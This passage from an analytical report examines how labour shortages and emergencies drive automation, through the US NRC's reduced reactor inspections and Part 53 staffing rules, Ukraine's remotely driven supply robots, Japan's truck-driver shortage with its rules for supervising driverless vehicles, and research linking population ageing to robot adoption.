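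King's paper acknowledges drawbacks, including that inspectors may miss hidden design faults without large teams and may take longer to notice when a plant's performance starts to slip. The agency plans to review the results by December 2028. That review will be harder to interpret because the threshold for publishing a finding has also changed. A drop in published findings after 2026 could mean that plants improved, that inspectors looked less, or that the same faults no longer meet the threshold.

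Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, two senior Democrats on the congressional spending committees, wrote to the agency in September asking for the analyses behind its changes, all internal objections, and the level of deterioration that would make it restore a requirement (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The last request matters most for whether the cuts can be reversed. King says inspectors can still do more at a plant that performs badly, but the specialists have to be available. The NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. King expects the cuts to affect how many people the regional offices need. If those offices shrink, the agency would have to recruit and train inspectors before it could restore the old programme.

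### Whether an emergency caused the cuts

King gives two causes for the NRC's changes to its inspection programme. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the agency to report on how it could improve its inspections. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed it to revise the programme to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. King mentions the pandemic only to explain the dip in findings in 2020 and when listing Franke's report among several sources of suggestions that the staff reviewed. The paper therefore gives little support to the idea that the NRC learned to do without inspectors in 2020 and then made the arrangement permanent, although the timing might suggest it.

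Before COVID-19, the NRC's staff had also wanted to inspect less. Power Technology reported that in 2019, after a year of consultation, they proposed revising the sample sizes and hours for a number of baseline inspections. Lyman says that the plant owners' trade association had also campaigned for years to replace the government's mock attacks with self-inspection. The NRC resumed full mock attacks in 2022, which suggests that the pandemic had not persuaded it to give them up.

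At most, experience from the pandemic in 2020 made a minor part of the cuts easier. Inspectors will do more document reviews remotely, and King proposed that one of four new radiation protection procedures should require no visit. Plants and inspectors had worked out how to do this kind of review during the pandemic. But King justifies the change on the grounds that the work consists almost entirely of checking documents and data, and that saving travel fits the ADVANCE Act. All radiation protection inspections together account for only 71 of the remaining 1,245 hours.

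A second possible emergency was the national energy emergency that Trump declared on 20 January 2025, on the grounds that the country's energy supply was inadequate. Neither King's paper nor the NRC's published explanations of the two votes cite the declaration. The ADVANCE Act predates the declaration by six months. Trump issued the executive order four months after the declaration, and he wanted to quadruple nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. Nilsen links the new interest in nuclear power to demand from AI data centres. Worry about electricity supply therefore probably contributed to the political pressure for the order, but this does not show that the declaration caused the cuts.

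The NRC would probably have made some reduction under the ADVANCE Act alone, because its staff had favoured one since 2019. It is harder to say how much of the 38% reduction is due to the executive order. The staff first planned to revise the data that plants report about their own performance, and turned to cutting inspections after meetings with the industry. Camacho (2026), in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, describes the cuts as part of a reorganisation, pushed by the administration, that would strengthen the licensing of advanced reactors. The 2020 emergency had sent inspectors home but had not removed them from oversight, and ordinary politics, a new law and a good safety record are enough to explain the later cuts.

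### Reactors that may need fewer people

The NRC also approved a rule in March 2026 that could reduce the number of reactor operators and inspectors. Under the rules for existing plants, the agency examines and licenses each reactor operator individually, and a site with one running reactor normally needs at least two senior operators and two other operators on every shift. Part 53, the new licensing rule for advanced reactors, loosens both requirements for some designs. It is optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*.

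The main distinction is whether the plant's safety depends on human action. The owner of a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can show that it meets the safety criteria without human action in the accidents considered for its licence. For example, a reactor might shut itself down as it heats up and lose its remaining heat to the surrounding air. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that such a plant can use generally licensed operators. The plant trains and qualifies them under a programme that meets the NRC's requirements, so they don't each have to pass an NRC examination for a personal licence. The rule also allows smaller crews and remote operation, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*.

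The NRC says that Part 53 gives designers and operators more flexibility while keeping plants safe. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* notes that the agency's older rules were written around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so other designs needed a series of exemptions. The argument for relaxing the staffing requirements is reasonable up to a point, since requiring four operators in case they have to prevent a meltdown makes little sense for a reactor that would not melt down without them.

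But operators do more than respond to the accidents that a designer has analysed. An operator on site may smell burning insulation or catch a contractor working on the wrong valve. An operator in a distant office, like the remote bridge keeper, would probably miss both. Operators may also find it harder to contradict their employer if they qualified through its own programme than if they hold a personal licence from the government.

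Part 53 was not a response to a recent emergency either. In a January 2019 law, Congress ordered the NRC to write new rules for advanced reactors, and the agency published its proposal in October 2024, before the energy emergency. The rule affects reactors that companies have yet to build, so it does not remove anyone from an existing control room, but fewer people may ever hold jobs in which they could watch the new reactors and stop them.

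These sites may also have no resident inspectors. King's promise of two per plant covers only today's large water-cooled reactors, and the NRC is still deciding whether the new reactors need any. It could license a reactor with a small remote crew and no resident inspector, leaving no one from the plant or the regulator permanently on site to notice what the sensors do not measure.

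## Supply robots in Ukraine

The Ukrainian army has increasingly sent remotely driven ground robots, instead of soldiers, to take food and ammunition to the front. New York's grid company protected its operators by keeping the virus away from their control rooms, but the army cannot keep danger away from the roads its soldiers have to use. By October 2026, the robots were making about a thousand trips a day.

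### Why supply runs became so dangerous

In the first years after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, trucks and pickups could still drive fairly close to the front, but small drones ended that. A pilot steers a first-person view (FPV) drone through its camera and crashes it into a target. Newer models trail a fibre-optic cable, so jamming does not affect them. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that Russian pilots hide these drones along supply routes and wait for a vehicle to appear. According to the Lowy Institute (2025), an Australian think tank, the "kill zone" grew in about a year from a few kilometres to as much as 15 or 20, and moving in and out of positions became the most dangerous task at the front. Units lost so many pickups that they ran short.

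Drones also forced troops to scatter, which left more positions to supply. According to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), large trucks take supplies to distribution points in the rear. Pickups, then all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally soldiers on foot carry them forward. Each transfer reduces the load and creates a pattern of movement that Russian reconnaissance can detect. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their posts.

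Ukraine was also running short of soldiers. The Insider's *Robots in arms* (2026) attributes the shortage to failed mobilisation policies and widespread desertion, and lists it among the reasons robots became much more prominent in 2025.

Robots are also cheap compared with what the state pays when a soldier dies. The Insider puts that compensation at 15 million hryvnias, about $340,000, or enough for around 35 robots. Near the city of Pokrovsk, where the fighting was especially heavy, a supply robot survived an average of two trips, or about $4,900 a trip. On these figures, a robot costs the state less than sending a soldier if the soldier's chance of dying on the trip exceeds about 1.4%, or about 0.7% each if the robot replaces two soldiers. Including the cost of the robot's crew would raise that threshold, while including the cost of wounded soldiers and any value placed on a life beyond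 the compensation would lower it.

Russia faces similar danger and pays similar compensation, but has used far fewer robots. Alexei Chadayev, who runs a Russian drone developer, admitted that their use had declined, partly because commanders feared losing expensive equipment. The Insider concludes that a Russian commander often finds it easier to risk a soldier than a robot. An emergency can make human work extremely dangerous and expensive without leading to automation if the people giving the orders bear neither the danger nor the expense.

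### One delivery

Soldiers load food, water, ammunition or batteries onto a low tracked or wheeled robot. The usual load is 200 to 300 kilograms, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). The robot carries the load from the last point that ordinary vehicles can reach at tolerable risk to the position being supplied.

Somebody then has to choose a route. Washington Monthly (2026) describes a night in the operations room of a unit that sends explosive robots into Russian bunkers. Several operators studied that day's satellite images to plan a five- or six-hour journey. Supply crews have to get past the same craters, mines and drones, and they also often travel at night to avoid being seen.

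An operator drives the robot remotely, using its cameras. The link may be radio, a Starlink satellite terminal, a fibre-optic cable or a relay carried by an aerial drone. Hills, buildings and trees weaken radio signals. Starlink works at any distance, but the connection is often too slow for clear video. A cable resists jamming but can break. Units switch between these methods according to distance, terrain and Russian interference.

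Driving a robot by camera is slow. Jorge Rivero, writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, recalls spending nearly forty minutes moving a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan. None of its four cameras gave a clear view of what its tracks were about to hit. In Ukraine, one unit reported that a single robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving, or nearly five hours a trip.

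At the other end, soldiers unload the cargo and may load a wounded comrade or broken equipment for the return. Many robots never arrive. A Ukrainian officer quoted in a later Lowy Institute article said that in some conditions they fail four times out of five. A robot that loses its signal can get stuck in a crater, where an FPV drone will probably find it. Maksym Vasylchenko, who heads the robot maker Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day.

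If the wreck is within reach, the crew may send another robot to tow it back. Technicians repair it or strip it for parts. They also modify new robots for local conditions, since a vehicle that works in a ruined town may get stuck in a forest. Rivero reports that brigades keep workshops of ten to twelve people inside their drone battalions because sending a robot to the factory would take too long.

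### How many people a robot needs

Published accounts give no standard crew size. The minimum is one operator, since each additional drone generally requires another, according to Bidochko. A mission typically needs a team to supervise and support it, according to the 2025 Lowy article. Longer missions presumably need relief drivers too; in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch one casualty from a position near Pokrovsk.

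Ukrainian robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026. If each took five hours, roughly 210 robots were moving along the whole front at any given moment. Around 630 operators could have covered this by driving eight hours a day, every day of the month. The real number of operators must be much higher, because they also plan, wait, train and drive missions that fail, and they are spread over hundreds of units.

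Repairing ground robots may take more people than driving them. By May, 230 units were using the robots. If each unit had a workshop of eleven technicians, there would be about 2,500 technicians in total, although some units probably had no workshop and the workshops also maintain aerial drones. This estimate excludes loaders and planners.

Supply robots save labour only because drones have made pickups unusable. A pickup with one driver can carry around a tonne, as much as four robots with four operators. Without pickups, soldiers would have to carry supplies on foot, and moving one robot's load would take twelve or thirteen of them carrying 20 kilograms each.

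### Growth in missions

Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) gives the ministry's monthly totals, the best series available.

| Month in 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions | Growth on previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | 6% |
| March | 9,072 | 14% |
| April | 11,028 | 22% |
| May | 14,059 | 27% |
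| June | 16,663 | 19% |
| July | 19,935 | 20% |
| August | 25,136 | 26% |
| September | 28,491 | 13% |
| October | 31,398 | 10% |

The total for the ten months is about 171,000 missions. It had passed 100,000 by 20 August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). The ministry has slightly revised the figures for some months, including June, for which it first gave 16,676.

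Up to May, the growth came almost entirely from more units using robots. Bidochko reports that the number of these units rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Missions per unit fell slightly, from 64 to 61.

The figures come from a system in which units earn points for documenting successful missions and can exchange the points for drones and other equipment on a state marketplace. The government announced points for supply missions in September 2025, so some of the early growth may come from units starting to record trips they were already making. Specialists verify the claims, which limits exaggeration, but the totals leave out failed missions, so they don't show how often missions succeed.

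In April 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, set a goal of moving 100% of frontline logistics to robots. The ministry planned to contract 25,000 robots in the first half of the year, and had contracted just over 22,000 by August. By then Evgeniy Khmara had become minister, and the ministry's August statement still mentioned shifting frontline logistics to robots but gave no percentage.

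There is no national figure for how close the army is to that goal, only shares reported by units. An officer in the 3rd Assault Brigade put its share at 70%. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) reports a battalion commander's estimate of 80% for the Third Army Corps, which includes that brigade. Around Pokrovsk, and in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, the reported share is up to 90%.

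These units are probably among the heaviest users. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved 300 tonnes by robot in January 2026. At 250 kilograms a trip, that would be 1,200 missions, about a sixth of those recorded in Ukraine that month. It is also unclear what total the percentages are based on. Large aerial drones deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions, and a unit might or might not count those deliveries as frontline logistics.

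### Are robots replacing soldiers?

An operator in the Khartiia brigade, call sign Gurni, rejected the idea that robots are replacing soldiers. "Where there is no infantry, it is not yet our territory," he said in *Are Robots Replacing Soldiers in Ukraine War?* (Zakharchenko, 2026). Soldiers still have to search buildings and hold ground. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026), Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, accepts that robots already allow some people to leave the front line but thinks current technology cannot replace soldiers at scale.

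The best-known counterexample is a robot with a machine gun that held a position for about 45 days in late 2025. An officer told the Atlantic Council that the robot was alone there and that soldiers serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours. But according to The Insider, operators sent it out each morning to cover a crossroads and brought it back in the evening. In both accounts, people drove, aimed and maintained the robot, though fewer of them had to be in the line of fire.

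Senior officers have made larger claims. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, forecast that units using robots could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually 80% fewer. Another 30% figure has changed meaning as it spread. Bidochko traces it to a 2024 model, which the General Staff used to estimate that systematic use of robots could cut losses by up to 30% in the units they support. Rivero presents it as a reduction that the General Staff says has already happened. A model's upper estimate is weak evidence of lives saved, but 31,000 driverless trips a month through the kill zone have very likely saved some.

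In November 2026, Maksym Zhorin, deputy commander of Ukraine's "Centre" group of forces, said that a robot could not replace a soldier but could take over some of a soldier's functions. That fits supply work well, because a person still drives the vehicle but no longer has to be inside it.

### Leaving the place and leaving the decision

A supply robot takes the driver out of the vehicle, but a person still makes the driver's decisions. The soldier who used to drive a pickup to a trench decided when to leave the road, whether a dark patch was a mine and whether to turn back. The robot's operator makes the same decisions from a shelter. In the terms used for the bridge keeper, the army has moved from on-site to remote operation.

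Some of these decisions have nothing to do with driving. In March 2026, a robot returning from a supply run in Kostiantynivka came upon a group of soldiers, one of them wounded, and carried him to an evacuation point. Presumably the operator saw the group on camera and decided to stop, whereas a vehicle following a stored route would have driven past. During another evacuation, a wounded man took out a grenade and held it for part of the journey while soldiers talked to him over the link to calm him down.

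A remote operator still can't hear a drone or get out to free a jammed wheel, as a driver could. The operator sees only what the cameras show, and mud can cover the lenses. During one winter evacuation, three wounded soldiers did part of the work a driver would have done by cleaning the robot's camera and watching the sky for Russian drones.

Distance may also change what people refuse to do. A driver who will not cross the kill zone can force a commander to reconsider whether a position is worth holding. An operator in a cellar risks much less and has less reason to refuse. The soldiers in the trench are still in danger, and a commander who can keep them supplied may leave them there for longer. This is speculation, since nobody has compared how often drivers and operators refuse orders. If it is right, the people who deliver supplies have less influence over commanders' decisions, even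 though the number of people involved has hardly changed. The army still depends on its operators, who could stop the supplies by refusing to work.

Dependence on people can also return quickly. Russian units used unregistered Starlink terminals to control robots until the terminals were blocked in February 2026. Most units then went back to short-range radio, and some operators had to stay near the robot, which defeats its purpose. In November, Ukraine said that its attacks on Russian robots were forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. The numbers behind this claim are doubtful. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) compares the claim with the General Staff's own count, which was only 3,213 since 2022. But a return to crewed supply runs is plausible, because an army that still has drivers and trucks can use them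 again, though with heavy losses.

### Jamming and the pressure for autonomy

Remote driving has two weak points, the operator and the link to the robot. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the ministry, said in May 2026 that connectivity limited the use of robots more than hardware did, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026). Since mid-2026, Russia has used dedicated systems to jam the frequencies that Starlink terminals depend on. A robot that could continue on its own after losing the signal would be less likely to be stranded.

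Operators are scarce for the same reason as other soldiers. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s expanding robot army can help address manpower shortages* notes that units struggle to release people for training when they need them in combat. Software that let one person look after four robots would ease the shortage, but it would also change the work to supervisory operation. A supervisor watching four video feeds might notice a hole in the road, or a wounded man beside it, too late.

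Full autonomy is difficult in this terrain. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that navigating a battlefield takes a lot of computing power. An onboard computer makes the robot more expensive, which matters when it may last two trips, while a remote computer makes the robot depend again on a link that the enemy can jam.

More than 100 self-driving vehicles from the American company Forterra completed over 1,100 missions in nine months, but The Next Web's *Over 100 US-built autonomous ATVs have been fighting in Ukraine* (2026) reported that soldiers had mostly driven them remotely. The software could not recognise an unexpected enemy and respond. The head of another company, Ark Robotics, estimates that at most 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

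Developers have had more success with the narrower task of guiding a robot after it loses its signal. Tencore sells a module called AI Kit that takes over at that point and either continues along the route or returns the robot to base, following instructions that people gave it before departure. Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) reported in November that combat units had received more than 20 of these kits and that 210 more were on order. Together they would equip about 1% of the robots contracted in 2026. Vasylchenko said that, according to one regimental commander's statistics, the module had helped save more than 30% of the unit's robots. That figure comes from the seller, with no explanation of how the commander calculated it.

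Robots can now make longer journeys. In *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, Katola (2026) reported that Tencore said its system had driven robots along a 17-hour route, which the company called the first operation of its kind in the world.

With a module like this, people still decide whether to send the robot, what to load, which route it should take and what it should do if the link fails. But until the jamming ends, they cannot change the route if a bridge has collapsed, or call the robot back if the soldiers it was supplying have withdrawn. This is a small risk when the robot is carrying food, but it would be a serious one if the robot were armed, because nobody could cancel an attack on troops who had just surrendered.

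### Filling jobs behind the front

Mobilisation also took workers from factories, mines and utilities, and millions of people had left the country. Reuters reported in July 2024 that nearly three quarters of employers in a European Business Association survey were short of staff.

The state first responded by leaving some workers in their jobs. Companies classed as critical can exempt part of their staff from the draft, usually about half of those liable, with higher limits for energy and defence firms. Electricity companies have an especially strong case because people have to replace transformers and reconnect cables by hand after a missile strike, just as they restored power by hand after the 2015 cyberattack. Like the operators in New York, these workers kept their posts because nothing could replace them. But a man who resigns or is dismissed loses his exemption and can be called up,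 so he has much less freedom to quit even though the country needs him more than before.

Employers also hired people they had overlooked. Ukrainian law had barred women from most underground work, but the government lifted that restriction for the duration of martial law. By late 2023, according to Reuters, more than 100 women had taken underground jobs at one coal mine. Training programmes prepared women to drive lorries and buses, and firms took on more students and pensioners. Migrants have filled few of the gaps so far. Ukraine has a workforce of many millions but issued only thousands of work permits a year to foreigners in 2023 and 2024, and few people want to move to a country under bombardment.

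Some firms bought machines, but surveys and company examples do not show how many posts these filled. The number was probably relatively small. A factory that may lose power for hours a day, or be hit by a missile, is a poor place to put new equipment. Credit was also expensive. The central bank's main rate was 25% for a year from June 2022, and although inflation and subsidised loans reduced the real cost, many firms would still not have reached the cost model's tipping point for buying machines. In the Napoleonic wars, employers who lost workers adopted machines most readily where mechanics were plentiful, but Ukrainian factories have to compete for mechanics with the army and more than 200 robot manufacturers.

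Faced with the same labor shortage, the army automated a task that drones had made nearly impossible for people to do, while employers behind the front mostly looked for other workers.

### From the front to civilian use

Robots have helped civilians near the front. Soldiers found a 77-year-old woman who had left her village on crutches and fallen beside the road, and sent a robot with "Grandma, get in!" written on it. Near Lyman, a robot carried four residents on the first stage of a rescue that continued by boat. According to InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026), Tencore's product range now includes a platform for firefighting and rescue.

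Mine clearance is probably the best prospect, because mines will remain a danger after the war. As at the front, machines would take over work that could kill the people doing it. Rivero describes a Ukrainian machine that costs about $20,000 and clears 7,000 square metres a day. At that rate, 100 machines working 200 days a year would clear 140 square kilometres. This estimate doesn't account for breakdowns or the people needed to check that the ground is safe.

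Ordinary deliveries are a much weaker case. In peacetime, a van carries several times as much as a robot, travels faster than the robot's 15 kilometres an hour and needs only one driver. Ukraine's robots were not part of any peacetime transport plans that the war could have brought forward, so their use is not acceleration. Their use is also unlikely to persist, because returning to trucks would be easy once the roads were safe. Denain and Rivière found that wartime output tends to drop when military demand ends, and robot makers could face the same fall.

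The software could carry over to civilian work. A module that lets a vehicle follow a route without a signal, or lets one person supervise several vehicles, would be useful to a mine, a farm or a port. The army has also trained many people to drive vehicles remotely, and some of them will need civilian jobs. If each vehicle still needs its own operator, remote driving will mostly change where drivers work. Employers will need fewer drivers only if the software can handle most of the journey by itself.

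## Japan's shortage of truck drivers

Japan's freight companies had far longer to prepare for a limit on their drivers' overtime than the year or so in which Ukraine's army lost the use of its supply roads. Air Freight News reported that the limit came from a law passed in 2018, which took effect for truckers only in April 2024. Since then, truck drivers may work at most 960 hours of overtime a year, or 80 a month, which is still more than the 720 hours a year allowed for most other employees.

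Legislators wanted to protect drivers, who for decades had worked long hours for low pay. But drivers were already scarce. Their number peaked at 980,000 in 1995, and the World Economic Forum's *How an automated highway could help Japan's logistics industry* (2024) gives a projection of about 520,000 by 2030. Online shopping had also increased parcel deliveries by 23% in five years. The Japanese called the expected result the "2024 problem".

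### The forecasts and what followed

A government study group estimated that if nobody acted, Japan would lack 14% of the truck capacity it needed in 2024 and 34% in 2030, according to the Foreign Press Center Japan. The overtime cap was the main cause of the 2024 shortfall. Most of the increase by 2030 comes from drivers retiring faster than young people replace them, so repealing the cap would have solved only part of the problem.

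Far fewer than one load in seven went undelivered in 2024. That October, The Japan Times (2024) reported that some airports had struggled to get enough fuel and that fruit and vegetables had arrived late. NILIM, a government research institute, found that the supply of drivers who take shipping containers to and from ports closely matched demand.

The forecast for 2030 has also improved. In September 2026, News On Japan's *Isuzu Begins Full Development of Second-Generation AI Truck* put the possible shortfall at up to 25% of current freight. If that figure is comparable with the original 34%, the expected gap has narrowed by about a quarter. Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with policy, because Japan has been moving less freight as its population shrinks and it builds less.

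### Closing the gap without automation

In February 2024 the government published a plan to close the gap through several measures. The table shows how many percentage points of the needed capacity the government expected each measure to supply.

| Measure | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller trucks | 6.3 | 15.7 |
| Less waiting and loading time | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Shift to rail and sea | 0.5 | 6.4 |
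| Fewer repeat deliveries | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Other measures | – | 2.0 |
| Total | 14.3 | 34.6 |

Driverless trucks do not have a line of their own. Officials planned to close the gap almost entirely by using the existing drivers better.

The largest contribution was to come from fuller trucks. The average Japanese truck carries roughly 40% of its capacity, partly because shippers want small, frequent deliveries. The Japan Times reported that firms had started sharing trucks, which had been unthinkable before the cap, and that dairy companies were considering standard containers. Since 2019 Japan has also allowed truck combinations of up to 25 metres on some expressways, so one driver can pull about two trucks' worth of goods. These vehicles suit regular traffic between large depots, but not deliveries to shops on narrow streets.

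Parliament also revised the logistics laws in 2024. The official outline on Japanese Law Translation calls on shippers, logistics companies and consumers to act together, since a haulier cannot fill its trucks or shorten queues on its own. The government aimed to raise capacity by 16% through fuller loads and to cut each driver's waiting and loading time by 125 hours a year, both within three years of the law taking effect. Since April 2026 the largest shippers have had to appoint a senior manager for logistics and submit plans.

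Nobody has published a full account of how much each measure has delivered, but a rough estimate is possible. Raising the average load from 38% to 40% of capacity would let the same trucks carry about 5% more. Waiting and loading took about three hours a trip in 2024, about the same as in 2020, so efforts to shorten them had contributed almost nothing. The share of parcels needing a second delivery had fallen from about 12% to 10%, against a target of 6%. That reduction contributed about one of the three points planned. Rail container traffic had hardly grown, although the government wanted to double rail and coastal freight in about ten years. By this estimate, the measures had supplied about 6 of the 14 points by the end of 2024. Weaker demand, an overly pessimistic forecast and drivers working beyond the legal limit could each account for some of the rest.

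Higher pay would address the shortage more directly. Truck drivers earned less than the average Japanese employee and worked about a fifth longer, and the cap could widen the pay gap by cutting their overtime pay. The Foreign Press Center Japan noted concern that drivers would leave for other industries. In March 2024 the government raised its recommended freight rates by an average of 8%, and in 2025 parliament passed a law that will forbid rates below a haulier's costs. The government was still phasing in these rules in 2026. Employers had more than two vacancies for each driver looking for work in 2024, so pay had not yet risen enough to attract the people they needed. Japan also has too few workers overall, and a pay rise in one industry draws them from others without adding to the total.

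In 2024 Japan opened its skilled-worker visa to foreign drivers of trucks, buses and taxis, with a limit of 24,500 people over five years. Applicants have to pass skills and language tests and obtain a Japanese licence, and arrivals in 2025 were far below the limit. Even if all 24,500 came and drove trucks, they would add less than 5% to the 520,000 drivers projected for 2030.

### Driverless trucks and the automated freight route

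In 2026, driverless trucks had not reduced the driver shortage, because Japanese freight trucks on public expressways still had people on board. The Digital Agency's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), the government's plan for self-driving transport, describes the progress of trials up to July. In March the start-up T2 drove a truck about 500 kilometres between the Tokyo and Osaka regions without anyone taking over, but at Level 2 of the usual automation scale, which requires a driver to watch the road throughout. A Level 4 system needs no driver, because it does all the driving under set conditions and stops the vehicle safely if it cannot continue.

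Since March 2025 the government has reserved a late-night priority lane for self-driving trucks on about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei expressway, between Tokyo and Nagoya. Roadside equipment warns the trucks about merging traffic and obstacles ahead. The transport ministry, MLIT, was aiming for Level 4 trucks on expressways from fiscal 2026, and Isuzu, the largest Japanese maker of commercial vehicles, is aiming for fiscal 2027. In the United States, the company Aurora started commercial Level 4 runs between Dallas and Houston in April 2025.

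By May 2026 Japanese authorities had issued 12 permits for Level 4 operation, all for local passenger services. The Digital Agency says that most projects are still short trials or run in small areas, and that self-driving local services cost more than ones with drivers. The government wants 10,000 self-driving service vehicles, including buses and taxis, by 2030. Even if all 10,000 were trucks and each did the work of two drivers by running day and night, they would replace 20,000 drivers, slightly fewer than the foreign recruitment quota would supply.

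The planned freight route between Tokyo and Osaka will take longer still. Unmanned carts would carry goods around the clock on a separate track about 500 kilometres long, running beside, between or beneath the lanes of existing expressways. The ministry planned trials for around 2027 and hoped to open a first section in the mid-2030s, too late to reduce the shortfall forecast for 2030. The route would also require far more construction than self-driving trucks, which can use existing roads.

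Driverless expressway trucks would still leave work for many drivers. In one likely arrangement, a local driver takes the truck to a hub near the expressway, the truck drives itself from there, and another local driver collects it at the far end. Suppose ten trucks each spend six hours on the expressway and an hour with a local driver at either end. With a driver for the whole trip, they need 80 hours of work in total, and they still need 80 if a separate person watches each truck from a control room while it drives itself. If one person watches five trucks, the total falls to 32 hours, of which 20 are local driving. Whether driverless freight relieves the shortage therefore depends largely on how many trucks one person is allowed to watch.

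### What Japanese law requires of people

Japan created a permit for Level 4 operation without a driver in an April 2022 amendment to the Road Traffic Act, before it had driverless trucks. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *特定自動運行に係る許可制度に関する解釈及び運用上の留意事項について* (2023), a circular to officers, explains how to apply the permit rules. An operator needs a permit from the public safety commission of every prefecture on the route, so a truck from Tokyo to Osaka would need several. Each commission must also consult the mayors along the route about whether the service benefits local people, but their objections are not binding.

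The operator must appoint a supervisor for each run, who either rides in the vehicle or works in a control room. A supervisor in the control room must have equipment that continuously receives clear pictures from all around and inside the vehicle, along with sound and the vehicle's position. The supervisor must be able to talk to people in the vehicle and beside it. The equipment must record what it receives and raise an alarm if the connection fails or deteriorates.

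The supervisor's powers are narrower than a driver's. Supervisors start and end runs, and they must end one immediately if the monitoring equipment stops working properly. Once a vehicle has stopped, they check whether it is blocking an ambulance, standing on a level crossing or in breach of a police officer's instructions, and have it moved if necessary. After a crash they call the fire service, report to the police and send an on-site responder, whom the operator must also appoint, to clear hazards from the road. The law sets no deadline for the responder's arrival, so the police must judge whether the operator's plan is fast enough.

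Under the law, anyone standing by to steer or brake as conditions require, even remotely, is a driver rather than a supervisor. A supervisor needs no driving licence unless the job includes driving the vehicle after the automated run ends. The Digital Agency reports that the national police have been working out rules for an intermediate role, in which a person advises a stuck vehicle so that it can continue by itself.

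The circular does not limit how many vehicles one supervisor may watch. Commissions decide the number for each permit, when they judge whether the supervisor could carry out all the duties. Shin Kato (2023) reported in *レベル４の自動運転移動サービスにおける乗務員乗車型と遠隔監視型について* that one person watched three small passenger vehicles in the town of Eiheiji. In some cases the number had risen step by step on a single route, but as of August 2023 no commission had allowed one person to watch vehicles on several routes. Kato also thought that a supervisor with several vehicles could hardly also act as the on-site responder, so each increase in vehicles per supervisor saves somewhat less labour than it seems to.

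The government wants each person to watch many more vehicles. The Digital Agency expects that relieving the labour shortage through automation will eventually require one person to watch dozens of vehicles, and it plans to support trials in which one person watches several trucks. Japanese law could permit this without amendment because it sets no minimum crew like those that protect some railway workers elsewhere.

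Even a supervisor with only a few trucks may not be watching them. Under the circular, the equipment must always receive the pictures but need not always display them. A supervisor could therefore comply with the law while the screen shows another truck, and learn of a problem only when an alarm sounds. This relies on the software to recognise its own mistakes, which it does not always do. In October 2023 one of the Eiheiji vehicles hit a riderless bicycle beside its path because its software had not recognised it as an obstacle. Nobody was hurt, but the service stayed closed until the following March.

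As that closure shows, people outside the operating company can still intervene. After a crash, the local police chief may suspend a permit for up to 30 days if the danger is urgent. The commission can suspend it for up to six months or revoke it. Individuals are less accountable than a driver would be. According to the circular, if a programming error makes a vehicle break a traffic rule, there may be nobody to punish unless someone tampered with the software or knowingly left the fault in place.

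Freight companies must also assign a safety officer to a driver's non-driving duties, such as inspecting the vehicle before departure, checking how its cargo is loaded and keeping records. MLIT allows the supervisor to hold both posts and to do the work remotely with suitable equipment. One person in a control room could thus do most of a driver's remaining work, although someone near the truck would still have to tighten a loose strap.

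### Ageing and robots in other countries

Factories offer better evidence than trucking on how employers respond to a slowly developing labour shortage, because they have had machines that can do the work for decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared the ageing of several dozen countries with their adoption of industrial robots between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55, who do most of the manual work in factories. They included projections for the later years because a firm buying a robot has to consider who will be available to work in the future.

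Differences in ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. In a 2018 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that a country where the ratio rose by 10 percentage points more than elsewhere added about 0.9 more robots per 1,000 workers over the period. This is a large effect, since the average increase was about 3.

A thriving manufacturing industry might affect both ageing and robot adoption, for instance by attracting young immigrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birth rates from the 1950s onwards to predict ageing, since robot prices decades later could not have influenced those births. They still found that ageing countries adopted more robots. These countries also imported more of other kinds of automated machinery, but not more machinery in general. Within the United States, areas that aged faster were more likely to have firms that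 install robots. The response to ageing was strongest in industries that relied on middle-aged workers and had more tasks that machines could do.

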